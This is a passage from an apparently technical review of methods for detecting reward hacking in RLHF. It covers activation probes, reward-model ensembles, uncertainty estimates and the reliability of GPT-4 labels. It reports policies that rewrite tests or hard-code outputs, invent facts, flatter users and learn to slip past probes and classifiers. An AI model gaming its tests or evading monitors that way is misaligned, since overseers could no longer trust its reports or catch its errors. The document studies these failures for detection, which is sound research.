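The hack adapter had the highest score and rarely exploited anything, while the adapter with 10% gaming data scored below the control and exploited about 16 times as often. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that the score describes a hidden state of the policy that leads to gaming only in some situations. The table fits at least as well with the simpler explanation that the classifier mostly detects the hack adapter.

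Some evidence also links the activation scores to behavior. Within the 50% adapter, at one length of reasoning, the scores predicted with an AUC of 0.83 whether the next action would be an exploit. That result comes from 39 exploits and is the best of several combinations of features and reasoning lengths.

A cutoff of 0.5 is also a problem because the control adapter's average, 0.495, is just below it. The control averages were 0.005 for Llama and 0.075 for Falcon, so a developer would have to set the cutoff separately for each model and task.

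### Labeling answers from a single policy

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the adapter problem by taking all its examples from one policy. Qwen3-8B had up to three turns to solve each programming problem and was told to make the tests pass by any means necessary. It sometimes rewrote the tests or hard-coded the expected outputs. GPT-5.4 labeled most of the 173,561 attempts, and a simple rule labeled those that failed without changing the tests. The researchers compared gaming and honest attempts at the same problem, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing which problems tend to lead to cheating.

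On new problems, the best probe of the activations recorded during generation reached an AUC of 0.987. A classifier using 22 simple features of the finished code and tests reached 0.985, so once the files are complete, the probe alone is barely better. Combining the two gave 0.997 and caught 99% of gaming attempts at a false positive rate of 1%. Running the policy again over the finished files and probing the new activations gave 0.998, but took about 32 milliseconds instead of 8. The main advantage of activations recorded during generation is that they are available before the code is finished. The probe on these activations reached 0.79 after a tenth of the final turn, 0.92 at the halfway point and 0.95 at three quarters, although it could also use evidence from earlier turns.

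This probe averages only the eight highest token scores. Averaging over all tokens, as in the March experiment, can hide a short run of high scores. If 20 tokens in a 600-token answer score 0.95 and the rest score 0.1, the overall average is 0.13, while the top eight average 0.95. In the HackTrace data, averaging over all tokens lowered the AUC to 0.974. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026), which examined coding agents built on Qwen3.5-27B, also suggests that brief spikes may predict gaming better than averages do.

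Meek and colleagues compared sentences in which the agent gamed the tests with sentences in which it explicitly declined to. The activation patterns overlapped, probably because both kinds of sentence mark a decision near the end of the agent's reasoning. A probe trained to distinguish gaming from ordinary reasoning would therefore partly detect that the agent was about to finish.

The definition of a positive example also matters. When Jiang and colleagues labeled only successful cheating as positive, failed attempts counted as negative. On problems with editable tests, one set of activation probes trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.30 for detecting cheating attempts, successful or not, so it usually ranked them below honest work. With all attempts labeled as positive, the same design reached 0.96.

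### Gaming learned through reinforcement learning

A probe for RLHF has to work on policies that learned to game the reward on their own. None of the later studies tests the March classifier on such a policy, but several test other probes.

*From Rebound to Remedy* computed a reward-hacking direction without any examples of gaming. It averaged the difference in activations across pairs of everyday sentences that differed only in whether they expressed taking an illegitimate shortcut. In two small models trained with GRPO, this direction separated gaming from other attempts with an AUC of 0.97. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached only 0.51 to 0.57, so those style features don't explain the result.

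Jiang and colleagues also tested a HackTrace probe on a policy trained with a penalty from a text classifier. The policy learned to cheat in ways that the classifier missed, but the probe, which was not used in this training, still flagged 96% of the cheating.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a much worse result on biographies. The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to invent facts because the reward favored detail. A probe trained on other datasets caught 68% of the gaming in its own training data but only about 30% of the gaming that emerged during reinforcement learning. The probe's flags also influenced the policy's training, so part of the drop may have come from the policy learning to evade the probe.

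How well a detector transfers may depend more on the kind of gaming than on how the policy learned it. The HackTrace probe was tested on forms of cheating similar to those in its training data, while the biography probe was not. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), a detector trained on sycophancy or on excessive length detected the other with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. For transfer to or from cheating on code, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62. Text detectors have a similar problem. Quan and colleagues trained language models to detect gaming on five of six sources, holding out each source in turn for testing. Training improved detection on all but one of the held-out sources.

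A probe with a high AUC can also add little if the gaming is obvious. The LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a 0.5-billion-parameter model that learned to copy a wrong answer from the prompt because a faulty checker accepted it. A probe reached an AUC of 0.998, but comparing the answer with the number in the prompt caught every case. Before the model had written anything, the probe's AUC was 0.565, close to chance. This was a single run on a toy task. Still, probes are more promising for detecting gaming of a learned reward model, because no such comparison would expose the chinchilla refusal.

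Probes might also warn of gaming before it appears. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) uses probes and other measures to track whether a policy in training can predict which wrong programs will pass the tests. Detecting this ability would be a warning about the training run rather than any single answer, since a policy can have the ability without using it.

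### Labeled examples or reference outputs

A good classifier can detect a much smaller change than an outlier score can. MOP misses most moderate shifts along a single dimension, but a classifier can learn which dimension to test if the labeled examples indicate it.

The drawback is that the classifier can't detect a new kind of gaming that leaves its weighted sum unchanged. For example, a classifier trained on letters full of superlatives might not flag the chinchilla refusal. MOP could flag that refusal without any earlier example, but it could also flag an excellent answer in an unusual format.

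InfoRM stays fixed while the policy trains, so the same text keeps the same latent representation. The policy's activations, however, change with its weights, so a classifier fitted at the start may become less accurate even if the policy writes the same kinds of answers. *From Rebound to Remedy* found that the shortcut direction hardly changed during training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between before and after, but other directions may be less stable. A developer can avoid the problem by running the classifier on a frozen copy of the original policy, but this requires processing every answer a second time.

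Developers can also use the outlier score to find training data for the classifier. People would read a sample of the outputs that MOP flags, label the overoptimized ones, and use the harmless outliers as honest examples. The sample should also include some unflagged outputs, because otherwise the training data will lack the kinds of gaming that MOP misses.

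## Using reward uncertainty as a warning sign

Reward uncertainty is an estimate of how far off the reward model's score for an output may be. Like an outlier score, it requires no labeled examples of gaming, but it depends on how well the reward model's training data covered similar outputs.

### Why training finds the errors

During reinforcement learning, a reward model error that raises an output's score has the same effect on the policy as a real improvement. Training therefore favors outputs that the reward model overrates. The reward model's largest errors tend to occur where it had little training data.

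Suppose familiar answers have a true quality of 0, and the reward model's errors on them follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. Unfamiliar answers have a true quality of −1, but the errors on them have a standard deviation of 2. When one answer of each kind is scored, the unfamiliar one scores higher 31% of the time. With 100 answers of each kind, the highest familiar score is about 1.3 and the highest unfamiliar score is about 4.0, so the top-scoring answer is almost always unfamiliar. Searching through more answers therefore lowers the true quality of the one selected. In the simple case that Gao, Schulman and Hilton worked through, the errors had the same spread everywhere, so true quality never fell as the search grew.

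An estimate of the reward model's uncertainty would single out answers that are unfamiliar to the model. It wouldn't show whether the model overrates or underrates them. The score of an excellent answer in an unusual format may be as uncertain as the score of a bad answer. The model is more likely to be overrating an unfamiliar answer if the score is also high.

The KL penalty doesn't show whether a reward score is unreliable. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the penalty is zero for a bad answer that is equally improbable under the policy and the SFT model, however wrong its score is. If the answer is less probable under the policy than under the SFT model, the penalty is negative.

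### Missing data and divided opinion

A detector should measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data, because only this kind suggests that the reward model's score may be wrong. If no comparison in the training data contained an invented citation, for example, the reward model has no basis for scoring one. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in labelers' choices, and more data doesn't reduce it. Suppose people prefer a short answer about chinchillas to a long one exactly half of the time. After a million comparisons, a reward model could give the two answers equal scores with little epistemic uncertainty, even though nobody could predict the next labeler's choice.

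The Bradley–Terry probability doesn't distinguish between disagreement among people and gaps in what the reward model has learned. A prediction of 50% can mean that people are evenly divided or that the model has learned nothing relevant.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Thomas Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the gold model's labels, as in the InfoRM simulation, because human annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. Unlike human disagreements, which are mostly about close comparisons, random reversals affect obvious comparisons just as often. Reversals also add to epistemic uncertainty. A label that is wrong a quarter of the time carries at most 0.19 bits of information instead of 1, so the reward model needs about five times as many comparisons to learn as much.

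### Disagreement in an ensemble

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting weights of the layer that outputs the score and the order of the training data. Where the data determines the score well, the five models should agree. For scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ from $K$ models, the mean and variance are

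$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

Here are two answers to the same prompt:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1.8 |
| B | 8, 1, 2, 1, 3 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 1 |

For answer B, the deviations from the mean are 5, −2, −1, −2 and 0. Their squares add up to 34, so the variance is 34/5 = 6.8. Answer B has the higher mean only because one model gave it an 8; the other four scores average 1.75. A policy that maximizes the mean can exploit that one model's error, but the high variance and the low minimum score are both warning signs.

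Part of the variance can be meaningless, though. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so each reward model can add its own constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt. If one of five otherwise identical models adds 3, the scores for each answer to that prompt have a variance of 1.44, although the models agree on every comparison. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. A developer can also subtract each model's score for the SFT answer to the same prompt before computing the variance.

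The variance of five scores is also a rough estimate. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) puts the relative error of a variance estimated from $K$ models at $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, if the scores are normally distributed. The error is 71% for five models, and reducing it to 25% would take 33 models. Averaging the variance over a large batch makes it more reliable for monitoring a run, but some error remains because the same five models score every output.

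The mean, the lowest score and the mean minus a multiple of the variance are all ways to turn the five scores into one cautious estimate. Hahami and colleagues show that all three follow from the formula

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

A very large $\beta$ gives the mean, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the result is the mean minus $\text{variance}/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 1$, the full formula gives 1.69 for answer B and 1.99 for answer A, so A ranks higher. The shortcut for normal distributions gives −0.4 for B, which is lower than any of its five scores. The variance rule can penalize an answer too much when a single score is far above the rest.

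### Cheaper ensembles

Five full reward models take five times the memory of one. Zhai and colleagues instead kept one frozen base model and trained five LoRA adapters. Plain adapters were too similar to give a useful estimate of uncertainty, so the researchers added a training term that rewards differences between the adapters.

The term is the sum of the singular values (the nuclear norm) of the adapters' stacked weight matrices, divided by the stacked matrix's overall size (the Frobenius norm). For two one-row adapters, the ratio is 1 if both are (1, 0), and 1.41 if one is (1, 0) and the other is (0, 1). Raising the ratio pushes the adapters to use different directions.

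Zhai and colleagues then trained one policy against each type of ensemble. With plain adapters, the standard deviation of the scores rose quickly while outputs were still good, at a KL divergence from the SFT model of 0 to 50. It therefore differed little between these outputs and the overoptimized ones that followed, at a divergence of roughly 50 to 100. With the diversity term, the standard deviation rose gradually throughout, which makes it a better warning sign for a run. However, the curves show only averages, so they can't be used to judge how well the standard deviation separates good from bad outputs at the same stage.

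The diversity term also raised the accuracy of a Llama2-7B reward model from 71.0% to 72.0%. A measure of the gap between predicted probabilities and actual accuracy fell only from 0.496 to 0.485 (zero is perfect).

A design that needs even less compute gives a shared base model several linear output layers. According to the overview in *UMM-RM* (2025), LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than these linear ensembles.

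### Uncertainty from one model's last layer

A standard reward model multiplies its last-layer embedding $e(x,y)$ by a vector of weights $\phi$ to obtain the score. The base model learned much of its representation from vast amounts of text, but $\phi$ comes only from the preference data. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024), the uncertainty of a score therefore depends on how well the preference data covered the embedding's direction:

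$$U(x,y) = b\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1} e(x,y)}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_{j} e_j e_j^\top$$

The sum runs over the embeddings of all chosen and rejected answers in the preference data. The constant $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible, and $b$ depends on the data and the desired confidence level.

Suppose that 99 training embeddings are all (1, 0) and $\lambda = 1$. Then $M$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With $b = 1$, the uncertainty is $\sqrt{4/100} = 0.2$ for a new answer with the embedding (2, 0) and $\sqrt{4/1} = 2$ for one with the embedding (0, 2). The two embeddings have the same length, but the second answer has a higher uncertainty because the training data contains no information about its direction.

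Zhang and colleagues prove that, assuming an infinitely wide network, the true reward differs from the score by at most $U$ plus a constant, with high probability. The constant doesn't affect how outputs rank by uncertainty, but if it is large, a small $U$ doesn't guarantee an accurate score. The formula also covers only errors in $\phi$, so it misses any flaw that the embedding doesn't record.

The method works with any trained reward model whose last layer is linear. Like Mahalanobis distance, $U$ takes little compute once the developer has stored the inverse matrix.

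To test the formula, Zhang and colleagues used LLaMA-7B for the policy and the proxy reward model, and a 13-billion-parameter gold model. Every 10 steps of PPO, they recorded the proxy reward, the gold reward and the uncertainty of the policy's outputs. On both Anthropic's dialogues and Reddit summaries, uncertainty rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, roughly as large in total as the single proxy model, tracked the gap less well, especially on the summaries. Using five models didn't fix this.

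These results support using $U$ to monitor a training run. They are weaker evidence for using it to flag individual outputs, because any two quantities that rise during training will appear related. Comparing outputs from the same training step would remove the effect of time.

### How the formula relates to Mahalanobis distance

If the $n$ training embeddings have mean zero and $\lambda$ is small, $M$ is approximately $n$ times their covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Then

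$$U(x,y) \approx \frac{b}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top \Sigma^{-1} e(x,y)}$$

The second square root is the Mahalanobis distance from the training data. The factor in front is the same for every output, so the two measures rank outputs identically.

MOP instead uses the distance from the SFT outputs in InfoRM's latent space. It measures from the mean, whereas $U$ measures from the origin, which matters when the mean is far from zero. For example, suppose one-dimensional training embeddings have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. An output at 15 has a Mahalanobis distance of 5, which is extreme. Leaving out the common factor, $U$ is $15/\sqrt{10^2 + 1^2} = 1.49$ for this output and 0.995 for an output at the mean, so the extreme output seems only 50% more uncertain than the most typical one.

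### From distance to the worst plausible reward

In October 2025, Miao and colleagues used this connection to justify penalizing Mahalanobis distance. Their derivation treats the distance as a measure of how far an output's true reward might fall below its score:

1. Assume a linear reward $\theta^\top h$, where $h$ is the latent representation and $\theta$ a vector of weights.
2. Fit weights $\hat\theta$ to the comparisons. The true weights $\theta^*$ should then lie in a confidence set:

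$$(\theta^* - \hat\theta)^\top \Sigma_{\mathrm{rm}} (\theta^* - \hat\theta) \le B, \qquad \Sigma_{\mathrm{rm}} = \sum_i (h_i^w - h_i^l)(h_i^w - h_i^l)^\top$$

3. Replace $\Sigma_{\mathrm{rm}}$ with $\Sigma_{\mathrm{sft}}$, the corresponding sum of $hh^\top$ over SFT outputs. This relies on the approximation $\Sigma_{\mathrm{rm}} \approx 2\Sigma_{\mathrm{sft}}$, with the factor of 2 absorbed into $B$.
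4. Find the weights in the confidence set that give the output its lowest reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that reward is

$$\hat\theta^\top h - \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma_{\mathrm{sft}}^{-1} h}$$

5. Replace $h$ inside the square root with $h - v$, where $v$ is the average latent representation of SFT outputs. Apart from a constant factor, the square root is now the Mahalanobis distance.

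For example, let $\Sigma_{\mathrm{sft}}$ have 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and let $B = 1$ and $\hat\theta = (0.5, 1.5)$. Before the last step, an output at (2, 0) has a score of 1 and a worst plausible reward of 0.8. An output at (0, 2) has a score of 3 but a worst plausible reward of 1.

### Testing the assumptions

Miao and colleagues overstate the connection when they call the distance penalty theoretically equivalent to optimizing this worst-case reward. InfoRM's decoder is a small neural network, so the reward isn't linear in the latent representation, and training changes the encoder along with the decoder.

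Replacing $\Sigma_{\mathrm{rm}}$ in the third step is less secure. It assumes that the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from the SFT model. But in the experiments, the SFT models were trained on ShareGPT conversations, while the comparisons came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, a 52-billion-parameter model wrote the answers in the base portion of the helpfulness data. The covariance of a 7-billion-parameter SFT model's outputs needn't match theirs.

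Even with answers from the right model, the two answers in a comparison share a prompt. Suppose that, along some latent dimension, differences between prompts contribute a variance of 3 and differences between answers to the same prompt contribute 1. SFT outputs then have a variance of 4, so the approximation predicts a variance of 8 for chosen-minus-rejected differences. The actual variance is 2, because the prompt's contribution cancels. The derivation therefore overstates the information the comparisons contain about this dimension by a factor of four, which makes the uncertainty half as large as it should be. Zhang and colleagues' matrix $M$ sums single embeddings rather than differences, so it can overstate the information in the same way.

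Preference labeling also makes the chosen and rejected answers differ from independent SFT draws, but this doesn't affect the approximation. If a labeler ranks two independent draws, the ranking only determines which one is labeled chosen. Swapping them reverses the sign of $h^w - h^l$ and leaves the product in $\Sigma_{\mathrm{rm}}$ unchanged.

Miao and colleagues also assume that latent representations have mean zero, because InfoRM's training pulls them towards a distribution centered at zero. The tiny cosine distances in their experiments suggest that the mean is not zero. Subtracting $v$ in the last step could therefore change the result a great deal, but it doesn't follow from the earlier steps.

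There is a better reason for the subtraction. Since comparisons determine only differences between rewards, the meaningful quantity is an output's lead over some reference. The worst plausible lead over the average SFT output is

$$\hat\theta^\top (h - v) - \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{(h-v)^\top \Sigma_{\mathrm{sft}}^{-1} (h-v)}$$

and $\hat\theta^\top v$ is the same for every output, so it doesn't affect which outputs the policy prefers. With this starting point, the centering follows from the derivation, provided that $\Sigma_{\mathrm{sft}}$ is also computed around the mean.

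Miao and colleagues also change the objective when they replace a single set of worst-case weights for the whole policy with a separate set for each output, treating the two as equal. Suppose a policy writes outputs at (0, 2) and (0, −2) equally often, with the same matrix and $B$ as before. With separate weights, each output loses 2 points of reward. But the weights that are worst for one output are best for the other, so the average loss under a single set is zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that penalizing each output separately is more pessimistic. Separate penalties still make sense for flagging single outputs, since each flag concerns only one answer.

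Given these problems, a developer could measure the uncertainty more directly. They would compute $\Sigma_{\mathrm{rm}}$ from the actual comparisons and let $\delta$ be the difference between the latent representations of the policy's answer and an SFT answer to the same prompt. The quantity $\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma_{\mathrm{rm}}^{-1} \delta}$ then measures the uncertainty in the reward difference between the two answers, and the subtraction cancels much of the prompt's effect. It is an open question whether this measure would detect overoptimized outputs better than MOP.

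### When every model makes the same mistake

An ensemble reveals only errors on which its members differ. If each model's error is $c + \epsilon_i$, where $c$ is shared by all the models and $\epsilon_i$ is independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, then the variance of their scores depends on $\sigma^2$ but not on $c$. Averaging $K$ models gives an expected squared error of $c^2 + \sigma^2/K$, so adding models reduces only the second term. If all five models overrate the chinchilla refusal by 3 points, their scores for it can be as close together as their scores for answer A.

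Eisenstein and colleagues studied where the errors that reward models share come from. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, using different random seeds for the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For example, the 770-million-parameter models for summarization had an average accuracy of 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

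The models differed much more on outputs that one of them had selected. Two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers from a set of 16 more than half the time. When one reward model picked the best of several answers, models from other pretraining runs scored its choice much lower than it did. Models from the same pretraining run scored it too high, and larger models didn't close this gap. Ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning, like the one Coste and colleagues built, therefore understate the uncertainty.

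Reward models also disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post every 2,000 steps and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell most under a weak KL penalty and between models from different pretraining runs. This is direct evidence that disagreement can warn of a run going wrong.

Pretraining the ensemble members differently didn't remove all the errors they shared. For the assistant task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data contained lists. After training against the ensemble or any of three of its members, about half of the policy's answers contained them. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest sequence of text they shared with the post. When the reward was for factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers,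 which is an easy way to avoid factual errors. In each case, all members of the ensemble rewarded the change.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that all members of an ensemble may extrapolate in the same wrong way far from their training data. For example, suppose five models give a cautious tone weights of 0.9, 0.95, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.1, and the training answers have caution levels up to 2. At a level of 10, the average score is 10 and the standard deviation is only 0.7. People might prefer a little caution and dislike a lot, but none of the five models has learned that.

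Mahalanobis distance could detect the answer with a caution level of 10, because the distance grows whether or not the models agree. It would be less useful for the lists, which appear in 8% of the preference data. A single list isn't unusual, so its distance and the ensemble's disagreement may both be low. The evidence is in the whole batch, which has 500 lists among 1,000 answers when about 80 would be normal.

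Pretraining five large models just to build a detector usually costs too much. A cheaper way to get varied reward models would be to fine-tune them from different developers' open models, such as Llama and Qwen. They would still learn from the same comparisons, so they would all share any bias the labelers had.

### Bayesian reward models

A Bayesian reward model keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single estimate. The simplest version does so only for the last layer. If those weights follow a normal distribution with covariance $S$, the variance of an output's reward is $e^\top S e$. When $S$ is proportional to $M^{-1}$, the standard deviation is proportional to $U$, so this version misses the same cases as the embedding formula.

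In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Zhibin Duan and colleagues model the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Their reward is a sum over latent factors,

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k \Phi_k$$

where $\theta_k \ge 0$ is the strength of factor $k$ in an answer and $\Phi_k \ge 0$ is the weight of that factor for all answers. Both are random. The spread of $\theta$ represents ambiguity in people's preferences, and the spread of $\Phi$ represents the model's own uncertainty about what matters. If a factor's weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, it adds 0.1 to the standard deviation of the reward of an answer with a strength of 1, but 1 at a strength of 10 (considering only that factor and treating the strengths as fixed). To isolate the epistemic part, a developer could draw several values of $\Phi$, average the reward over $\theta$ for each, and compute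 the variance of those averages.

Built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained on 40,000 comparisons, this reward model predicted 74.2% of held-out preferences. InfoRM reached 71.6%, an ensemble of standard models 69.9%, and a single standard model 68.8%. With 400,000 comparisons, its lead over InfoRM shrank to 0.8 points. Duan and colleagues also measured length bias on a test set in which the worse answers were deliberately longer. The correlation between length and score was 0.488 for the standard model and 0.123 for theirs.

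These results concern the quality of the reward, and the main experiments don't test whether outputs with a large spread in $\Phi$ are more often overoptimized. The design also has the same weakness as an ensemble. If the comparisons consistently favored caution, that factor would have a high weight with little uncertainty, and a far too cautious refusal could still score well.

These estimates are useful only if outputs with higher uncertainty have larger errors. In a purely theoretical paper, Hahami and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the labels. A comparison usually gets the same label whether 51% or 99% of people would decide it that way. They recommend recording the labelers' confidence and training with the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probability. The ordinary logarithmic loss can also use such labels, so recording confidence probably matters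 more than changing the loss. In a simulation with a gold model, a developer can check the estimates by grouping outputs by uncertainty and measuring the average error in each group.

In a 2026 paper cited by Hahami and colleagues, Xu and colleagues also use uncertainty to decide which outputs to send to a stronger language model for judgment. If a developer did this with the most uncertain 1% of 10,000 outputs, the stronger model would judge only 100 answers, and it could let an excellent answer in an unusual format keep its high score. But it would never see a refusal that the reward model confidently overrates.

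## Measuring false alarms and missed cases

To count a detector's false alarms and missed cases, researchers need to know which outputs are overoptimized. In the work on latent distance and energy loss, most of the labels come from GPT-4, so a detector that agreed perfectly with GPT-4 would be only as good as GPT-4's judgment.

### How GPT-4 labels an output

GPT-4 receives a prompt and an answer but not the reward. In the October 2025 instructions from Miao and colleagues, an answer counts as hacked if it severely repeats itself, refuses a harmless question out of excessive concern about safety, or strays far from the question. GPT-4 replies with "Yes", "No" or "Invalid". The energy-loss paper gives the same criteria in different words and adds that refusing an inherently unacceptable request, such as help with violence, doesn't count as hacking, and that "Invalid" means GPT-4 is quite uncertain.

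In an appendix to the energy-loss paper, Miao and colleagues compared these labels with people's judgments. Two annotators with experience in alignment research each judged 200 cases drawn at random from AlpacaFarm. When they disagreed, they reassessed the case until they reached a consensus. GPT-4's labels matched the consensus in 97.5% of cases. The annotators also judged 200 Reddit summaries, whose labels came from InfoRM's latent space instead of GPT-4, and the agreement was 95%.

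With only 200 cases, GPT-4's true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 94% to 99%. The bigger problem is that the appendix doesn't separate false alarms from missed cases or give the number of overoptimized outputs. If only 10 of the 200 were overoptimized, a judge that always answered "No" would reach 95% agreement. The table shows what the reported figures could mean if 20 were overoptimized.

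| Labels from | Disagreements | Recall if all are missed cases | Share of flags that are right if all are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (dialogue) | 5 | 75% | 80% |
| InfoRM (summaries) | 10 | 50% | 67% |

Recall is the share of overoptimized outputs that a detector flags. The 95% in the second row is the closest thing to a published error rate for InfoRM's latent space. The appendix doesn't describe the rule that turned a position in that space into a yes-or-no decision, so a developer couldn't reproduce the figure with MOP.

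Small labeling errors can also distort a later test. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 outputs are overoptimized, and GPT-4 labels all 20 correctly but mislabels 25 normal ones as overoptimized. A perfect detector would flag only 20 of the 45 outputs labeled overoptimized, so its measured recall would be 44%.

### What the labels leave out

The annotators judged outputs by the same descriptions that GPT-4 received. Their agreement with GPT-4 shows that it applies the criteria much as people do, but not that the criteria cover overoptimization.

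GPT-4 can apply the written criteria correctly and still miss overoptimized answers. For example, a reward model that has learned to reward specific advice might give a high score to an answer that confidently recommends bathing a chinchilla in water every week. Chinchillas need dust baths, and water can harm them because their dense fur dries slowly. But the answer doesn't repeat itself, refuse or change the subject, so by the criteria GPT-4 should answer "No". The same is true of flattery, such as calling a user's weak poem a masterpiece, because the reply is relevant, concise and cooperative. The criteria also miss answers that turn everything into a list, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be a common result of training against reward models.

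The criteria can also count outputs that aren't hacking, because they don't mention the reward or require that reinforcement learning caused the flaw. The SFT model's original answer about chinchillas gave the whole description twice. GPT-4 could reasonably label that answer as hacking, although reinforcement learning hadn't started. Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the trained policy's outputs. Labeling the SFT outputs too would show how many of these flaws were present before reinforcement learning.

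These gaps probably make the detectors look better than they are. Long repetitions and irrelevant refusals differ visibly from ordinary answers, so their internal representations are likely to be unusual too. But the wrong answer about baths differs from a correct one by only a few words. A detector could have excellent recall on GPT-4's labels and still miss most errors of that kind.

### Plots without error rates

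Miao and colleagues' evidence for their detectors consists of t-SNE maps and histograms. Their three papers, including the appendices, report no false positive rate, recall or receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. As of December 2026, nobody outside the group appears to have published these figures for InfoRM's distances or for energy loss.

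The data needed to calculate the false alarm and missed-case rates already exists. Every output has a distance and a label, so calculating the share of each group above the MOP cutoff would take minutes. In the histograms, the overoptimized outputs form a separate group at large distances, which suggests that the cutoff would work well for the failures on GPT-4's list. But a small overlap is hard to see in a histogram, and an overlap of 1% or 5% matters a lot when overoptimized outputs are rare.

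MOP curves from training give some indirect evidence about false alarms. Normal outputs that the detector flags count toward MOP, so a low MOP limits the false positive rate. For example, if MOP were 3% when at most a tenth of the outputs were overoptimized, the false positive rate could be no higher than 3.3%. In the October 2025 experiments, MOP stayed low early in training, which suggests that the first improvements rarely trigger the detector. The curves are less informative about later training, when normal outputs may have moved further from the SFT outputs.

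For energy loss, even this indirect argument is unavailable, because the energy-loss paper sets no cutoff.

### Judging rivals in InfoRM's latent space

Both 2025 papers also use InfoRM to compare methods. Miao and colleagues trained policies using their own methods, ensembles, and WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, and then looked for outliers in InfoRM's latent space. They say they chose this test because of the cost of other evaluations. In the October 2025 comparison, policies trained against InfoRM had fewer outliers than those trained against the alternatives.

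This comparison is circular because InfoRM helps to grade policies trained on its own reward. It uses the same latent representation to compute both the reward and the distance, so a flaw that its encoder discards, such as an invented citation, affects neither. InfoRM is more likely to catch a policy that exploits a flaw in another reward model, because InfoRM's encoder may have kept the relevant information.

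Suppose two policies each write 100 overoptimized outputs per 1,000. InfoRM might flag 90 of them for the policy trained against an ensemble but only 40 for the policy trained against InfoRM. The second policy would seem less than half as bad, although both are equally bad. The bias could be smaller, since some outputs that exploit InfoRM are far from the SFT outputs. A penalty on Mahalanobis distance adds to the bias by directly reducing the quantity used for grading.

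The energy-loss paper's comparison is less circular. Its method penalizes changes in energy loss and uses a standard reward model, so InfoRM's latent space is an outside measure. The result still depends on a detector with unknown error rates. Miao and colleagues defend using InfoRM by noting that it agrees closely with GPT-4, but the 2024 paper they cite for this supports it with plots. For the Reddit summaries, InfoRM also supplied the labels for the energy-loss histograms, so an error in InfoRM could affect both the labels and the comparison between methods.

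The papers also report comparisons of answer quality that avoid this circularity because the judges are people or a language model that played no part in training. These comparisons are better evidence that one training method beats another, but they don't measure how often the detector is wrong about individual outputs.

### Good outliers and ordinary-looking errors

An output can be unusual for the SFT model without being bad, and bad without being unusual.

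A good answer may be unlike anything the SFT model wrote. If the SFT model answers every question in one paragraph, and training teaches the policy to ask a clarifying question first, the new answers could all be outliers. Such false alarms should become more common as training succeeds, and also when the SFT model is weak, because the policy then has more room to improve.

A bad answer can be close to the SFT outputs because the SFT model makes mistakes too. If 3% of its answers flatter the user and reinforcement learning raises the share to 40%, each flattering answer may still be at an ordinary distance from the SFT outputs. The better the reference set represents the SFT model, including its faults, the more normal such answers will seem.

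Energy loss has similar weaknesses, because confidence alone may raise it and averaging can hide a short error.

### How many flags are right

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when overoptimized outputs are rare. If 1% of 10,000 outputs are overoptimized, a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 95 of the 100 overoptimized outputs and 495 of the 9,900 others, so only 95 of its 590 flags are correct.

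| Share overoptimized | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 30% | 2,850 | 350 | 89% |

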